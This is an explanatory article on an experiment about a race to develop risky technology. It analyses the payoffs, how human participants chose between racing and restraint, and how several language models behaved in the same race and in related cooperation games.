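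Suppose each player either restrains in all nine rounds or races in all nine. Two players who restrain get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each. If p is the maximum risk, two who race get (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p) each. If only one races, that player gets (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p), and the other gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

| Maximum risk | R | P | T | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
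| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The whole race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 51%, but no participants faced a risk in that range. Above 92%, restraint would be the dominant strategy. Of the two stag hunts, the one with a 60% maximum risk calls for a player to show restraint only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will too, while in the one with a 90% maximum risk, 3% confidence is enough.

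### Winning with a single risky move

Players do not have to choose one option for the whole race, however, and this makes restraint much more fragile than the table suggests. A player who races once and then holds back finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always holds back. Half a step wins the entire prize. If the race lasts N rounds, the winner has raced in only 1/N of them, so its payoff is

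(1 − p/N)(101.4 + N).

Against an opponent who always restrains, a player who makes a single unrestrained move earns 109 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 102 at 60% and 97 at 90%, averaged over the possible lengths of the race. A player who restrains throughout earns 59. Even in the most dangerous condition, the single move carries only about a 12% chance of losing everything. A player who always restrains is therefore easy to exploit at every level of risk in the experiment.

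Retaliation removes most of this advantage. If the rival copies the player's last move, it races in the second round and catches up, and the two share the prize. The player who raced once then gets about 59 points at 10%, 55 at 60% and 53 at 90%, so racing once gains almost nothing at 10% and lowers the player's score at 60% and 90%.

But a player can also open with a racing move and then copy its rival. If the rival also copies but opened with restraint, the two take turns racing, and the player who raced first is half a step ahead after every odd-numbered round. That player wins outright if the race ends on one of those rounds, which has a probability of 5/9. When the risk of disaster is 60%, opening with a racing move is worth about 62 points, slightly more than the 59 from restraint. At a 90% risk, it is worth only about 47.

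Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always show restraint, always race, open with restraint and then copy the rival, and open by racing and then copy the rival. Always showing restraint is never an equilibrium. When the risk of disaster is 10% or 60%, the equilibria consist of strategies that race from the start. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to open with restraint and then copy the rival.

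That last result depends on the unusual rule that only winners face the risk of disaster. A player who is careful in the first round and then copies a rival who always races stays half a step behind for the rest of the race. That player loses the prize but avoids the risk, and so keeps about 16.6 points, while a player who raced from the start and tied would expect 6.8.

### What the participants did

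Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis includes 338. After the first round, they raced 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected more restraint at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected participants who were more willing to gamble to race more. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles did not race more.

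The lack of any difference between 60% and 90% is surprising, since restraint requires much less trust at 90%. This may be partly because a few racing moves add little risk in either condition, though participants raced far more often than winning required. Inexperience may also matter. Each person played only one race, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the rules affect beginners much less than practised players.

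Participants did race more at 10% than at the other two levels. But Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. The groups also differed in other ways, with people from South Africa making up 69% of the participants at 10% and 23% at 60%. Once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the conditions are no longer statistically significant.

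*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* takes its title from the findings of an exploratory analysis of what players did after different histories. The coefficients below are from the fullest version of that analysis. They measure changes in the logarithm of the odds of racing, and the last column converts them into changes in the odds themselves.

| Difference between players | Coefficient | Odds of racing |
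|---|---|---|
| The rival raced in the last round | 0.607 | × 1.8 |
| The player is one step further ahead, after both restrained | −0.296 | × 0.74 |
| The player is one step further ahead, after only the player raced | 0.170 | × 1.2 |
| The player raced in the first round | 0.217 | × 1.2 |

The rival's last move is the best predictor of whether a player races. The figure in the table is for players who had just chosen restraint and whose lead was average. If such a player would otherwise race half the time, it races about 65% of the time after its rival has raced. The player's own first move has a weaker association with racing, which falls just short of statistical significance.

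The evidence about falling behind is less solid than the title implies. A bigger lead goes with less racing only when both players restrained in the previous round, and this result is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant when the first move is left out of the analysis (p = 0.113). After a player's own racing move, a bigger lead goes with slightly more racing. Being ahead also goes with slightly more racing overall in a simpler model, which doesn't let the effect of a lead depend on the previous moves.

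The results are muddled partly because players get ahead by racing. Winners raced 16 percentage points more often than losers, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*, which uses the same data. Leaders are therefore often people who like to race, which can hide any tendency for being ahead to make players race less. To separate the effect of being ahead from players' taste for racing, an experimenter would have to put players ahead or behind at random, as Kassab and Xie did in their patent race.

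The effect of the rival's move has a similar weakness. Players chose those moves themselves, and some pairs raced more than others throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient for the rival's last move then falls to 0.282 and is only marginally significant (p = 0.057), as is the coefficient for position (p = 0.064). They warn that their results are associations and don't show what caused a player's next move. It is still plausible that people respond to racing by racing, since people often copy their partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas too.

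None of these patterns predicts individual choices well. *Humans Are More Diverse* used the previous moves, the gap, the risk and the round to predict each choice, and reached a balanced accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Fitting a model to the results

Fernández Domingos and Han also put their four strategies into an evolutionary model in which players copy others who earn more. When players follow payoffs closely, the model predicts racing in 99% of choices at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, which is very different from how the participants behaved.

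The model fits best when players follow payoffs only weakly, with a selection strength of 0.01, and switch to a random strategy fairly often. It then roughly matches the participants' behaviour, including the small difference between 60% and 90%.

This is weak evidence that the strategies explain what people did. If all four were equally common, half of all choices would be racing moves at any level of risk, because each strategy is paired with one that makes the opposite choices. A model in which payoffs hardly matter will therefore predict close to 50% racing moves, and the participants' rate was not far from that. Many other models with as much randomness would probably fit about as well.

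### Nobody has tested a race with a shared disaster

The risk in this experiment is private. No published experiment appears to combine a race for a prize with a disaster that falls on all the players. The closest are experiments in which groups destroyed a common resource, but those players had no prize to win.

Fernández Domingos and Han's race would become such an experiment with one rule changed, so that a single draw decided whether the race ended in disaster and a disaster wiped out the loser's points too. A player who restrained against a constant racer would expect 5.4(1 − p) points, where p is the chance of disaster, instead of a certain 5.4. If players again choose one option for the whole race, a player would need more confidence that the other will restrain before restraining too. The required confidence would rise from 68% to 71% at a maximum risk of 60%, and from 3% to 12% at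 90%.

The larger change is that losing on purpose would no longer protect a player from the disaster. At 90%, a player who stays half a step behind a constant racer would expect 1.7 points instead of 16.6, less than the 6.8 they could get by racing from the start. Mutual racing would then become an equilibrium. In theory, sharing the disaster therefore makes restraint a little harder in this race. People might still hold back more, out of concern for the other player or because they expect the other to be more careful too, but it would take an experiment to find out.

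### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, each language model played against a copy of itself. Before choosing in each round, it read a description of the rules and the race so far. The table shows how often five of the models raced and, for comparison, how often people did after the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
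| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The choices of the two small OpenAI models hardly changed with the risk of disaster. Those of Google's Gemini models changed more than people's did, but the Gemini models still raced in more than half of their choices when the risk was 90%.

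Two models from Anthropic were more careful on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 raced 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 raced 33%. Claude Opus 5 almost always raced at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its average suggests that it also held back at 60% risk. These choices give both players the most points in each condition, 61.2 for mutual racing in the deadlock and 59 for mutual restraint in the stag hunts. But Claude Opus 5 was playing against its own copy, an unusually reliable partner, so these results don't show whether it would hold back against a Gemini model that kept racing.

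GPT-5.4-nano resembles people only in its average. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in predicting people's choices, but 7% in predicting that model's. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had a profile like the human one, with 51% for the rival's last move. Individual people also differed far more from one another. A clustering program sorted the first five rounds into 11 common patterns, and people used all 11, while Claude Opus 5 used two.

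### Whether a model understands the race

A model can choose SAFE or UNSAFE without having followed the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* therefore includes a test of comprehension, with these results:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
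| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

A model with these scores can recall the rules but can't keep track of the race, so its moves can hardly be a considered response to falling behind. Good recall of the rules is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow the game. However, the test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven compared with people, so it doesn't show how well those seven followed the game.

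Wording also changed what models did. In one test, a card with the correct payoffs and risks for each move raised the rate of racing from 52% to 61%, although the rules were the same and the players' average earnings barely changed. Another test presented the same game to Qwen2.5-7B as different stories. The model never raced when the story was about technology, but raced up to a third of the time in other stories.

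The researchers also replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour, compared with an abstract version of the game, when P stood for the safe option, but none did when Q stood for it. The model had failed the comprehension test for this version, so the result is better evidence of how it read the prompt than of its willingness to take risks.

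Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker had the largest effect. Changing the description from the most cautious of six to the boldest raised racing by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk, as measured by gambles, had almost no correlation with racing (r = −0.015). The two results are not really comparable, because the description works as an instruction, while the gambles measured a preference people already had. Still, anyone who uses language models to simulate racing firms could get almost any amount of racing by choosing the description.

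### Races with three to five models

*Humans Are More Diverse* also reports races among three, four and five copies of the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano raced 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano raced 84%, 87% and 84% of the time.

Adding players changes the incentives more than one would expect from these figures. With three players and a maximum risk of 60%, each expects about 36 points if all are careful and split the prize. A lone racer takes the whole prize and expects about 46, so restraint is no longer an equilibrium, even among players who trust each other completely. If all three race, each expects 18. A third player therefore turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, again assuming that players stick to one option throughout. Neither model clearly followed these incentives at 60% risk as the group grew. But with ten races for each combination of model, risk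 and group size, only large effects would have been detectable.

Position affected how often GPT-5-nano raced, while GPT-5.4-nano raced about equally often in every position. Without any description of its executive, GPT-5-nano raced 20% of the time when it led or shared the lead and 33% when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, it raced 63% of the time as a leader and 50% in last place. The paper suggests that this reversal arises because models that race a lot end up in the lead, an effect that may also make the human results harder to interpret.

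### Other games with high stakes

Language models also differ widely when the stakes are a fictional disaster rather than lost points. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios based on AI risks, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each scenario had the same payoff order as a standard game, and each model again faced a copy of itself. A model made one choice per scenario, so it could not retaliate or build a reputation.

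On average, the models chose the action with the best total result in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas, 57% of stag hunts and 77% of games of Chicken. These averages fit Oye's expectation that people cooperate least in a prisoner's dilemma, but the results for several individual models do not. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas but only 70% of stag hunts, where cooperation requires less sacrifice. Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated much less, in 2% of prisoner's dilemmas and 20% of stag hunts.

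Much of the models' cooperation depended on the story. When Cobben and colleagues presented the prisoner's dilemmas as bare payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Adding the payoffs to the story also made them more selfish on average. A model may therefore hold back because a scenario sounds dangerous, without having calculated the payoff from restraint.

The researchers also tried changing the games. The most effective change was adding a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player, which raised the share of best choices by 31 percentage points across all the games. Letting players exchange messages or sign contracts helped less. But in Chicken, messages raised mutual crashes from 6% to 26% and contracts raised them to 38%, because models often drove straight when told that their rival would swerve.
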